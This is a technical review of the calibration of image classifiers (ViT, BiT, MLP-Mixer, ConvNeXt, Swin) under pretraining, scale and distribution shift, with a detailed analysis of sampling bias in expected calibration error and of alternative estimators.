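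The same formulas suggest that increasing model size can't close the calibration gap between BiT and ViT under corruption either. BiT's ECE is about 0.118 at 60% error and 0.069 at 40%. A large BiT that misclassifies 40% of the images would still be worse calibrated than a small ViT that misclassifies 60%.

### Pretraining on more images and for longer

BiT is convenient for testing the effect of pretraining data size because Kolesnikov and colleagues pretrained the same networks on three datasets of very different sizes. Minderer and colleagues fine-tuned and evaluated two of these networks, including R101x3, which has 101 layers and three times the usual width. They measured ECE on clean ImageNet after temperature scaling.

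| Pretraining collection | Images | ECE of BiT-R50x1 | ECE of BiT-R101x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21K | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

Pretraining R50x1 on about 230 times as many images made no difference to its calibration. For R101x3, ECE rises and then falls as the number of pretraining images increases, varying by 0.0075, which is about the difference between the smallest and largest ViT. The paper gives no margin of error, so this variation could be chance or a real effect that doesn't steadily increase or decrease with the number of images. "No consistent effect" describes the R101x3 results better than "no effect".

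More pretraining data made the networks more accurate, particularly the larger ones. Higher accuracy at the same ECE is a Pareto improvement, so the extra data helped BiT. But with all three pretraining datasets, BiT stayed better than SimCLR and worse than ViT and MLP-Mixer on the plot of ECE against classification error.

The three versions of each network also differ in how long pretraining lasted, so the table mixes the effects of pretraining data and pretraining length. To separate them, Minderer and colleagues pretrained their own R50x1 and R101x3 networks. In one set of runs, they varied the number of images from about 1 million to 13 million, drawn from either JFT-300 or ImageNet-21K, and kept the number of training steps (weight updates, each on one batch of images) constant. In the other set, they kept the images constant and varied the number of steps from about 112,000 to 1.1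 million.

Each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each step, and it normally shrinks towards the end of training. Taking snapshots from one long run would have made the comparison less fair, because the early snapshots would have come from a network whose learning rate was still high. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned every network on ImageNet with the procedure that Kolesnikov and colleagues had used.

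The number of pretraining images had little consistent effect on ECE, but the number of pretraining steps did affect it. Pretraining R101x3 for about ten times as many steps lowered its classification error from 0.232 to 0.176 and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. The paper calls such increases slight, which is fair in absolute terms, but the ECE rose by almost half.

Longer pretraining therefore affects results on clean images much as greater model size does, improving accuracy and slightly worsening calibration. Shortening pretraining doesn't bring BiT onto the ViT curve, since the briefly pretrained R101x3 still has a higher error and a higher ECE than ViT-B/32.

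### What the BiT runs leave open

The paper claims that the amount of pretraining does not *fully* explain the differences between families. This is well supported for clean images, since BiT, most of the MLP-Mixers and probably the ViTs were pretrained on the same 300 million images and still differ. But this does not show that the amount of pretraining is unimportant for calibration, especially under distribution shift.

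The controlled runs are limited to about 13 million images. Only the comparison of the three collections goes up to 300 million, and it also varies the number of steps.

A more serious limit is that all the ECEs in these experiments are for clean ImageNet, whereas pretraining seems most likely to matter on shifted images. A collection of 300 million pictures probably includes many drawings, badly lit scenes and blurred photographs that ImageNet lacks, and a network trained on them may be less overconfident on similar images.

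The supplement contains one result on shifted images for networks with different amounts of pretraining. On ImageNet-R, Minderer and colleagues compared the expected cost of using BiT networks pretrained for few and for many steps, and the longer-trained, more accurate networks usually had a lower expected cost. But expected cost combines accuracy and confidence, so the comparison doesn't show which network was better calibrated. It also varies the number of pretraining steps rather than the number of images. The released measurements cover 180 models on all 79 test sets and may well include the BiT networks pretrained on smaller collections. If they do, someone could check how the amount of pretraining data affects calibration under shift without training any models.

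The experiments also use only one architecture, and a ResNet gains less from pretraining than a vision transformer. The survey doesn't include a ViT family pretrained on 1.3 million images, and the ViT advantage might be smaller at that scale or disappear. The gap would then depend on architecture and pretraining together, and experiments that vary only BiT's pretraining could not detect this.

### A transformer with 22 billion parameters

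Dehghani and colleagues at Google extended the ViT curve to a much larger model in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). They pretrained ViT-22B, which has 22 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as ViT-H/14, on about 4 billion images. They followed the 2021 procedure closely and used the same plotting code, but they changed the fine-tuning loss to softmax. ECE requires probabilities that sum to 1, and the sigmoid loss used for most models in their paper doesn't guarantee this because it scores each class separately.

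On clean ImageNet, ViT-22B achieved a better trade-off between error and ECE than earlier models, both before and after temperature scaling. This is evidence against the worry that calibration gets worse as networks grow. But ViT-22B is a single model, and it had more pretraining data as well as more parameters.

Dehghani and colleagues also measured calibration on ImageNet-C, averaged over 16 corruptions and five severities. The table includes two kinds of Plex model, which are vision transformers with extra components for estimating uncertainty. One component is BatchEnsemble, which imitates an ensemble with fewer computing resources and has members that share most of their weights. The other is a heteroscedastic output layer, which models how noisy each image's label is likely to be. The last column scores selective prediction, which is the model's performance when people review 0.5% of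 its predictions (higher is better).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Score with human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/32 | 70.1% | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Plex-L/32 | 71.3% | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| ViT-22B | 83.7% | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Plex-22B, BatchEnsemble output layer | 81.0% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Plex-22B, heteroscedastic output layer | 80.9% | 0.17 | 0.94 |

ViT-22B is about 70 times the size of ViT-L/32 and has a fifth of its ECE, but size may not be the only reason. The two models also differ in patch size (14 pixels against 32) and training recipe, and the results for ViT-L/32 come from an earlier study. Plex-L/32, which adds the two components to ViT-L/32, achieves most of ViT-22B's reduction in ECE with hardly any change in accuracy or size.

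At 22 billion parameters, the same kind of addition had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell by less than three points, but ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17 or more. Dehghani and colleagues call this surprising and suggest possible reasons. One is that they added the components only during fine-tuning, because pretraining took so much compute, whereas the smaller Plex models had BatchEnsemble from the start of pretraining. They may also not have searched enough settings. This change to the fine-tuned model affected ECE under corruption more than a 70-fold difference in size did.

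The 2021 power law for ViT offers a rough check on whether scale improves calibration beyond what accuracy predicts. At ViT-22B's average error of 0.163, the formula gives an ECE of about 0.015, close to the measured 0.01, so ViT-22B is about as well calibrated as its accuracy would suggest. The formula is less accurate for ViT-L/32, giving 0.028 against a measured 0.05. That may be because the 2021 fit used temperature-scaled models, while Dehghani and colleagues describe temperature scaling only for their clean-image comparison.

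Without temperature scaling, a model's ECE on corrupted images can also be low for reasons largely unrelated to its size. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current-generation models have a lower ECE on ImageNet-C than on clean images. They are underconfident on clean images, and corruption lowers their accuracy more than their confidence, which reduces the gap between the two.

### Other evidence on pretraining under shift

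Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, including recognising animals in photographs from new places and reading medical scans from different machines. Among the models that were not pretrained, ECE under shift tended to get worse as the models got larger, the reverse of the ImageNet-C result.

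The two results don't necessarily conflict. Roschewitz and colleagues compared six architectures, from a small ResNet to a vision transformer, so size and architecture changed together. Some of their training sets also had fewer than 40,000 images, close to the 45,000 in the 2017 experiments of Guo and colleagues, where larger networks were also worse calibrated. Perhaps size harms calibration when a network is large for the amount of training data, and pretraining on millions of images removes the problem. This would fit both studies, though neither tests it directly.

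Roschewitz and colleagues also made a comparison that the BiT experiments lacked. They trained ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, once from random weights and once from the weights of DINOv2, a foundation model (a network pretrained on a large general dataset for reuse in many tasks). The pretrained version was better calibrated under real shifts. Since both versions are the same size, the researchers credit the improvement to pretraining.

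This suggests that pretraining can matter a great deal for a transformer's calibration under shift. But the comparison is between pretraining and no pretraining, whereas even the BiT with the least data in the 2021 study was pretrained on 1.3 million images. The first million images may bring a large benefit and the next 299 million little more. Classifiers built on foundation models were also more accurate in this study, so some of their better calibration may accompany their better accuracy. Comparing the two versions of ViT-B at equal accuracy would help separate the effect of pretraining from that of accuracy.

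The kind of pretraining images may matter as well as their number. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares networks pretrained on satellite images with networks pretrained on ordinary ones, with the same simple classifier on top of each. The two groups showed no meaningful difference on clean data, but their calibration differed under shift. Tests on clean images alone would not have revealed this gap, which is a reason for caution about the BiT results.

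*Beyond Accuracy* attributes the gap to more than the images. Pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes blurring the pictures and altering their colours, so those networks have already seen some of the corruptions in the test. Pretraining on satellite images relies mostly on cropping and similar geometric changes. The networks also differed in architecture and capacity, and the researchers say that a proper test would hold both fixed and vary only the pretraining data. The BiT experiments came close to that design but measured ECE only on clean images.

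### Weighing accuracy against calibration

Within a family, the more accurate model is often the slightly worse calibrated one on clean images, so a user has to decide which matters more. Minderer and colleagues studied this with selective prediction, in which the user accepts a model's confident answers and rejects the rest, as a hospital does when it refers scans to a doctor. Each wrong answer that the user accepts has a cost $c_m$, and each rejection (abstention) has a cost $c_a$. If the model abstains on a share $r$ of the images and is wrong on a share $e_r$ of those it keeps, the average cost per image is

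$$\text{cost} = r\,c_a + (1-r)\,e_r\,c_m.$$

Suppose an error costs ten times as much as an abstention, so $c_a = 1$ and $c_m = 10$, and the model abstains on its least confident 20% of images. If it is wrong on 5% of the rest, the average cost per image is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 0.6$. If it is wrong on 8% of the rest, the average cost is 0.84.

Minderer and colleagues computed this cost for pairs of models over a range of abstention rates and cost ratios. BiT-R152x4 has an error 0.08 lower than BiT-R50x1 but an ECE 0.009 higher. R152x4 had the lower cost at every cost ratio they tested for abstention rates up to 70%, which covers most practical uses. The model with lower error also had the lower cost in most comparisons within the other families, and in the comparison between BiT networks with short and long pretraining. The results on ImageNet-R were similar.

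In these pairs, the gap in accuracy is much larger than the gap in calibration, so the result is unsurprising. A harder test compares ViT-B/32 with a ResNeXt-WSL network whose error is 0.03 lower and whose ECE is 0.03 higher. The more accurate model also had a lower cost in most practical settings here. Minderer and colleagues conclude that, for these families and costs, users should choose the most accurate model available.

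The calculation assumes the same penalty for every mistake, so calling an otter a beaver is as bad as calling it a school bus. It also assumes the same penalty for every abstention, however many cases the doctors already have. Minderer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes and abstentions have more complex consequences in practice, which may lead to different results.

Calibration also has little effect on the results because the method compares the models at the same abstention rate. If a model must abstain on exactly 20% of the images, only the order of its confidences matters. Replacing every confidence $p$ with $p^2$ would leave the abstentions and the cost unchanged, but it could make the ECE much worse. The analysis therefore measures accuracy and the ability to rank images by difficulty, neither of which ECE measures directly.

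Plex-22B has an ECE of 0.17 to 0.18 on ImageNet-C, far worse than the 0.02 of Plex-L/32, yet it scores 0.94 to 0.95 with human review, against 0.91 for Plex-L/32. People review a fixed share of the predictions in that test, so a model can do well even if its confidences are badly calibrated.

Calibration matters more to users who set a confidence threshold. Suppose an error has a loss of 10 and an abstention has a loss of 1. A calibrated model should then abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.9, since accepting an answer at exactly 0.9 has an expected loss of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, the same as abstaining. If the model is overconfident and is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, accepting those answers has an expected loss of 2 per image, twice that of abstaining.

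Corruption makes most models more overconfident, so a confidence threshold chosen on clean images would let through a growing number of serious mistakes as images get worse. The cost analysis covers clean ImageNet and ImageNet-R but not ImageNet-C, where the difference in ECE between ViT and BiT is largest. The advice to prefer accuracy is therefore sound for a hospital that can refer a fixed number of scans each day, but a hospital that refers every scan below a fixed confidence has more reason to care about calibration.

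## Statistical bias in the measured calibration error

ECE estimates from a limited number of test images are biased. After temperature scaling, the ECEs of ViT and BiT on clean ImageNet range from about 0.010 to 0.030. A perfectly calibrated network could score around 0.010 on the same test, so the bias is large enough to matter when comparing these models, particularly if it differs between families.

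### Two biases in opposite directions

Binning hides some of the calibration error, though narrower bins hide less. Suppose a bin holds 200 predictions with confidence 0.91 and 200 with confidence 0.99, and the network gets 95% of each group right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.04. Because averaging can cancel errors but can't create them, the binned ECE would never exceed the true calibration error if the number of images were unlimited.

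Measured ECE is too high on average when bins contain few images. A perfectly calibrated network is right about half the time when its confidence is 0.5, but on 400 such images it will often be right 47% or 53% of the time. ECE uses the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so chance deviations in either direction count as miscalibration. Using more bins increases this bias because each bin has fewer images.

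Minderer and colleagues discuss both biases and derive the size of the sampling bias for a squared version of ECE, in which each bin contributes the square of its gap.

### Deriving the sampling bias

Take one bin with $n_i$ test images. Let $C$ be the confidence on an image, and let $A$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. With unlimited images, the average confidence in the bin would be $\gamma$ and the accuracy $\alpha$, so the true squared gap is $(\gamma-\alpha)^2$. The test gives only the sample averages $\bar c$ and $\bar a$. The expected square of a random quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance, and averaging $n_i$ independent draws divides the variance by $n_i$. Therefore

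$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar c-\bar a)^2\right] = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\mathbb{V}[C-A]}{n_i}.$$

The last term is the bias, which is never negative. To see what it depends on, expand the variance:

$$\mathbb{V}[C-A] = \mathbb{V}[C] + \mathbb{V}[A] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C,A].$$

Since $A$ is either 0 or 1, $\mathbb{V}[A]=\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Let $\delta$ be the average confidence on right predictions minus the average confidence on wrong ones. Then

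$$\text{Cov}[C,A] = \alpha\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[C]\bigr) = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\delta,$$

and substituting both gives

$$\mathbb{V}[C-A] = \mathbb{V}[C] + \alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\delta).$$

The lemma in the paper has $(1-\delta)$ in place of $(1-2\delta)$, but the paper's own derivation ends with $(1-2\delta)$. A case with a known answer shows that the derivation is right. If one bin holds all the predictions of a perfectly calibrated network whose confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of $C-A$ is the average of $c(1-c)$, which is 1/6. Here $\alpha=1/2$, $\mathbb{V}[C]=1/12$ and $\delta=1/3$, so the derived formula gives $1/12+1/4\times1/3=1/6$, while the printed one gives $1/12+1/4\times2/3=1/4$. The error has little practical effect because $\delta$ can't be larger than the width of the bin.

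Weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ images and summing gives a total bias of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{V}[C-A\mid \text{bin } i]$. If the variance per bin stays about the same, doubling the number of bins roughly doubles the bias. The bias also depends on accuracy through $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is largest at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 100%. A network that classifies most images correctly therefore has a smaller bias than one that is right half the time, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

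### How large the bias is

The survey mostly reports ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, and the same reasoning gives ECE's approximate bias. In a narrow, perfectly calibrated bin, the measured gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n_i}$. The expected absolute gap is about 0.8 times that ($\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for a normal distribution). With 100 equal bins on 40,000 images, each bin has 400 images. At 50% accuracy the standard deviation is 0.025, so the expected absolute gap is 0.020 even for a perfectly calibrated network. The table gives this spurious ECE for the survey's test sets, with 100 bins and with 15.

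| Test set | Images | Spurious ECE, 100 bins | Spurious ECE, 15 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, or one version of ImageNet-C | 40,000 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.046 | 0.018 |

These are upper limits, because they assume an accuracy of 50% in every bin. On clean ImageNet most bins are far more accurate, and a bin of 400 images at 99% accuracy has an expected gap of only 0.004. A calibrated network with a confidence of 0.99 in 60 of the bins and 0.53 in the other 40 would be right on 80.6% of the images, as ViT-B/32 is. Its expected ECE would be 0.010, the same as the survey's figure for ViT-B/32. The real confidences are surely spread differently, so this doesn't prove that ViT-B/32 is perfectly calibrated, but most of its measured error could be sampling bias.

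The bias matters much less when the true error is large. In a bin of 400 images at 50% accuracy, a true gap of 0.01 gives a measured gap of about 0.0215 on average, barely above the 0.020 measured for a perfectly calibrated bin. A true gap of 0.05 gives about 0.0504. Sampling therefore obscures small differences between well-calibrated networks but has little effect on large differences.

Most ECE differences on clean ImageNet are small. The largest ViT has an ECE 0.007 above that of ViT-B/32, and BiT-R152x4 is 0.009 above BiT-R50x1, both less than the possible bias. The comparison between families is more reliable. The longer-pretrained BiT-R101x3 has an ECE of 0.028, against about 0.012 for a ViT of the same accuracy. The bias on this test set can't exceed about 0.020, and chance changes the ECE by only about 0.002 because it averages over 100 bins, so at least this BiT network must have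 a real calibration error.

Under distribution shift, the bias grows because some test sets are smaller and accuracy falls. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A have only 100 and 75 images per bin. When accuracy in a bin falls from 90% to 50%, the spurious gap grows by two thirds. ImageNet-C has 40,000 images in each version, so only the fall in accuracy matters there. A small part of the rise in ECE with corruption severity is therefore an artefact. At 50% accuracy, the power laws for ViT and BiT on ImageNet-C differ by 0.04. Sampling bias adds little to gaps this large, and it adds about the same to both networks at equal accuracy.

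In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated how often researchers would detect miscalibration of a given size. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and ImageNetV2 has only 10,000. With fewer than 500 images, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected.

### Changing the number of bins reverses a trend

The bias depends on accuracy, so the choice of bins can change a conclusion about how accuracy relates to calibration. Minderer and colleagues showed this with BiT networks that differ in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE plotted against classification error fell close to a straight line. The number of bins determined whether that line sloped up or down, and so whether more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated.

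A made-up example shows how this happens. Network A is right on 75% of 40,000 images and is overconfident by 0.015 everywhere. Network B is right on 85% and is overconfident by 0.025 everywhere. Suppose $\mathbb{V}[C-A]$ averages 0.12 over A's bins and 0.08 over B's. The table gives the square root of the expected squared ECE.

| Number of bins | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
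| 100 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.051 |

Using 400 bins reverses the order of the two networks. With 1,000 bins, most of each network's measured calibration error is sampling noise, and A has more noise because it is less accurate.

In the survey, larger networks in most families are slightly worse calibrated on clean images, as measured by ECE with 100 bins. Sampling bias inflates the ECE of the smaller, less accurate networks more, so the true increase with size is probably somewhat larger than the measured one. Using very many bins would hide this increase.

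Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, reproduced the reversal in a different setting. They trained a small convolutional network, MobileNetV3-Small, on different subsets of CIFAR-100 and evaluated checkpoints after temperature scaling. The trend between calibration error and prediction quality had opposite directions with 5 bins and with 2,000. All the checkpoints share one architecture, so the reversal comes from how ECE is estimated and can occur without any difference between architecture families.

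Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to an incentive to report less informative probabilities. A forecaster who knows and reports the exact probability of every event gets a large measured error when there are many bins, because each bin holds few events. If half the events occur, a forecaster who always reports 0.5 is far less informative but gets a much smaller error, because all the events fall into one bin. Lu and colleagues propose squared errors that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. In their experiments, these errors showed the same trend with 5 bins as with 2,000.

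That stability makes the proposed errors less suitable for measuring calibration alone. Among perfectly calibrated predictors, they tend to be lower for the more informative ones. A network can therefore get a lower error by separating easy images from hard ones, as well as by being better calibrated.

### How far the survey's defence goes

Minderer and colleagues give two reasons why the bias doesn't undermine their comparison of families. Changing the version of ECE rarely changes which models are Pareto-optimal, even when it changes the ranking by ECE alone. The families also rank in much the same order on the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, which don't use bins, after a linear fit removes the effect of classification error.

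Comparing calibration and accuracy together is a good precaution because two networks with the same accuracy on the same images usually have a similar bias, so a difference in their measured calibration error is more likely to be real. The Pareto-optimal models stay the same, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, since the most accurate network is always among them. The models that Minderer and colleagues name as stable are the largest MLP-Mixers and ViTs, which are also among the most accurate. The defence supports their advice on which model to choose, but it is weak evidence about trends within a family, where the choice of bins can change the sign of the trend.

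The bias can also differ between classifiers with equal accuracy. For example, suppose two perfectly calibrated classifiers are both right on 80% of 40,000 images. The first has a confidence close to 0.8 on every image. The second has a confidence of 1 on 60% of the images, all of which it gets right, and 0.5 on the rest. With 100 bins, the expected ECE is 0.016 for the first and 0.008 for the second. The second has a lower ECE only because it separates easy images from hard ones. If ViTs separate them better than BiT networks do, some of their measured lead in calibration on clean images could come from the estimator's bias.

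The Brier score has no binning bias, but it also rewards a classifier for separating easy images from hard ones. Both classifiers have a true calibration error of zero, yet the average squared difference between confidence and correctness for the predicted class is 0.16 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Regressing out classification error wouldn't remove this difference, because the two classifiers make the same number of mistakes. Since ECE, Brier score and likelihood agree on the family ranking, the ranking can't be purely an effect of binning. Their agreement doesn't show how much of the ViT advantage is better calibration and how much is a better sense of which images are hard.

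This bias matters less on corrupted images, where the gap in ECE between ViT and BiT at equal accuracy is several times larger than the 0.008 in the example. It matters more for the clean-image gap of about 0.016, especially because the families separate on clean images only after temperature scaling. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that the bias grows as a network approaches perfect calibration, and temperature scaling moves networks in that direction.

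### Better estimators

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) documented the problem before the survey. It compared versions of the calibration error that differ in their bins and in whether they square the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The ranking of recalibration methods, such as temperature scaling, depended on these choices. A method tuned to do well on one version did best on versions with similar properties. Bins with equal numbers of images gave more consistent rankings than bins of equal width when the number of bins changed.

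Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulating data with a known calibration error. They took the published outputs of four convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and fitted smooth curves to the confidences and to the relation between confidence and accuracy. They calculated the true error from these curves, then drew artificial test sets of various sizes and compared the measured error with the true one.

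Equal-sized bins had lower bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets. Roelofs and colleagues also proposed an estimator that keeps adding equal-sized bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They used each estimator to select one of three recalibration methods for ten trained networks. Selecting by the new estimator gave the same method as their best estimate of the true error for seven networks, compared with three for the standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Their results support the survey's choice of equal-sized bins, but they simulated only convolutional networks, so the results don't show whether the bias differs between those and transformers.

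More recent work avoids bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, compare predictions that have neighbouring confidences. They note that ECE cannot be estimated with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to a network's probabilities on some of the test images and measure how much it improves predictions on the rest. If the network is already calibrated, no correction should help. An imperfect correction finds only part of the error, so the estimate is too low on average, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. *V-ECE* also shows that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest setting. Measuring the same ViT and BiT networks with both V-ECE and binned ECE would give a rough range for the true difference.

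### Kernel measures of calibration

ECE normally considers only the predicted class. A network is strongly calibrated if, among all images that receive the same list of class probabilities, each class occurs as often as the list implies. With 1,000 classes, hardly any two images receive the same list, so kernel methods estimate these frequencies from images with similar lists, giving less weight to images whose lists differ more.

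*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) defines the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE). It estimates the true class frequencies as a function of the predicted probabilities and compares them with those probabilities, since the two are equal in a calibrated network. The paper contrasts the CKCE with a joint measure, which compares the distribution of pairs of predictions and true labels with the distribution expected of a calibrated network. The joint measure also depends on how often the network makes each prediction, so it can change even when calibration doesn't.

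Their toy example has two kinds of input, for which a model predicts probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 for both. The CKCE is 0.1 regardless of how common each kind is. ECE summed over both classes ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the mix, and the joint measure also varies with the mix. A measure that doesn't depend on the mix is attractive for comparing models under distribution shift, because a shift changes how often each confidence occurs.

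In the test most relevant here, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic took 1,000 ImageNet validation images and changed their brightness in steps of 10%, from 50% darker to 50% brighter. The ViT had a lower CKCE than the ResNet at every brightness level. With the joint measure, which network scored lower depended on the brightness. They consider the CKCE result consistent with Minderer and colleagues' findings.

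The agreement adds little to the case for architecture, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining and accuracy (80.4% for the ResNet, 85.1% for the ViT). The ResNet is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, while the ViT is a large transformer pretrained to match images with text, with an input resolution of 384 pixels. On the full validation set, the joint measure was the same for both, and a binned ECE over all the class probabilities was lower for the ResNet. That ECE isn't reliable evidence against the ViT, because dividing the space of 1,000 probabilities into bins creates far more bins than there are images.

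The kernel result has a similar difficulty, because a test set of 1,000 images has on average one image per ImageNet class. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) excludes strong calibration from its ImageNet experiments because estimating it over 1,000 classes is "statistically prohibitive". Moskvichev and Sejdinovic acknowledge that their estimator is also biased, and their best evidence for it comes from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They drew 500 random test images 1,000 times. The CKCE ranked four models in the same order as on the full test set in 700 draws, while the joint measure failed to do so in nearly half.

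The CKCE's stability under changing brightness may also be less useful than it looks. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic expected changes in brightness not to affect the relation between predictions and true frequencies. Under stronger corruption, most networks become more overconfident, so this relation changes, and a useful measure should reflect that. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic didn't test the CKCE on ImageNet-C, where the survey found its largest differences between families.

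### Comparing ECE values between studies

Different studies use different bins. Roelofs and colleagues described the 15 equal-width bins of Guo and colleagues as the most popular choice, while the survey uses 100 equal-sized bins and, in one variant, 15. On 40,000 images, using 15 equal-sized bins instead of 100 lowers the maximum sampling bias by 0.012, more than the difference in calibration error between the smallest and largest ViT.

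BiT-R50x1 and the ResNet-152 of Guo and colleagues, for example, have almost equal ECEs, both about 1.85%. Guo and colleagues tested on 25,000 images, so their maximum sampling bias was about 0.010, half that of the survey. Because they used 15 wide bins, their estimate also missed more of the true error. Both effects favour the older network, so the BiT network is probably better calibrated. Readers can compare ECEs within a study that uses one set of bins and one test set, but a difference of one or two percentage points between studies may come entirely from how each study measured ECE.

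## Later comparisons that include modern convolutional networks

BiT, the main convolutional family in the 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues, is a variant of the 2015 ResNet design, while ViT and MLP-Mixer were new at the time. The survey's results therefore can't show whether BiT's worse calibration came from convolution or from other parts of its older design and training.

ConvNeXt, a 2022 family of convolutional networks, helps separate these explanations. It began as a ResNet whose parts were replaced step by step with their transformer equivalents. It cuts the image into patches, as a transformer does, and uses normalisation layers, activation functions and a training recipe similar to those of transformers. But it has no attention, and passes information between positions only through convolutional filters.

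If convolution itself harms calibration, ConvNeXt should be about as badly calibrated as BiT. If it is instead as well calibrated as ViT, convolution can't be the main cause, but we still wouldn't know whether the newer design or the newer training recipe helped, because ConvNeXt changes both.

### ConvNeXt, BiT, ViT and Swin

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared six BiTs, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swin transformers. A Swin transformer computes attention only between patches in the same small window, and the windows shift from layer to layer, so information spreads across the image gradually, much as in a convolutional network.

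All thirteen networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The researchers downloaded the checkpoints from timm, an open-source library of image models, and tested them on ordinary ImageNet and four shifted test sets. They did not use ImageNet-C, where the 2021 survey had found its largest differences, and they report ECE without temperature scaling. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent, for the smallest and largest network in each family.

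| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.0, 3.5 | 62.7, 8.5 | 39.9, 15.5 | 27.3, 24.9 | 11.0, 42.9 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.2, 9.4 | 67.1, 15.8 | 47.6, 15.3 | 35.1, 31.5 | 30.8, 29.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5, 2.9 | 75.4, 2.9 | 62.5, 2.6 | 48.6, 8.9 | 52.6, 8.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.6, 2.4 | 77.2, 4.0 | 66.0, 2.9 | 52.7, 11.2 | 61.1, 7.5 |
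| ViT-B/16 | 78.0, 1.4 | 66.3, 4.7 | 43.2, 5.2 | 18.2, 13.0 | 24.2, 22.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4, 1.8 | 74.3, 5.3 | 61.5, 3.1 | 46.0, 10.7 | 47.1, 12.0 |
| Swin-B | 84.7, 8.4 | 74.7, 4.9 | 59.6, 2.2 | 45.1, 7.8 | 49.7, 8.8 |
| Swin-L | 85.8, 5.5 | 76.7, 3.0 | 64.2, 2.1 | 48.9, 8.7 | 59.5, 6.2 |

BiT is clearly worse calibrated than ViT, and accuracy doesn't explain the difference. BiT-R152x2, a network between the two in the table, has the same accuracy on clean images as ViT-B/16 (78.0%), but its ECE is 6.4%, against 1.4%. On ImageNet-R it is more accurate than ViT-B/16 (48.0% against 43.2%), but its ECE is about three times as high (15.4% against 5.2%). These results agree with the 2021 survey.

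ConvNeXt does not share BiT's problem. Its ECE on clean images is 2.3% to 2.9%, about one percentage point higher than ViT's. On all four shifted sets, ConvNeXt-B has a lower ECE than ViT-L/16, the ViT closest to it in accuracy. ConvNeXt-B is also slightly more accurate on each set, which may explain part of the difference in ECE. Even so, a purely convolutional network can evidently be about as well calibrated as a transformer.

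The two transformer families also differ widely in calibration. Swin-B and ViT-L/16 have almost the same accuracy on clean images, but Swin-B's ECE is 8.4% and ViT-L/16's is 1.8%. This gap is larger than the one between BiT-R152x2 and ViT-B/16. Under shift, however, the Swin networks are among the best calibrated. Swin-B's ECE falls to 2.2% on ImageNet-R even though its accuracy drops by 25 points, which suggests that it is underconfident on clean images.

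Pinto and colleagues conclude that neither transformers nor convolutional networks are better calibrated overall. Neither type had a general advantage in their tests of reliance on simple features, backgrounds and texture either. They also used a second version of ECE, whose bins adapt to the distribution of confidences. With standard preprocessing, the two versions differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points for the same network, so the type of binning matters little here.

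They also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using a score called the prediction rejection ratio. The score is 100% if every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one, zero if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and negative if the network tends to be more confident when it is wrong. On clean images, ViT-L/16 scored 76%, ConvNeXt-XL 74% and the BiT networks 67% to 70%. On ImageNet-R, twelve of the thirteen networks had negative scores, including ViT-L/16 at −34%.

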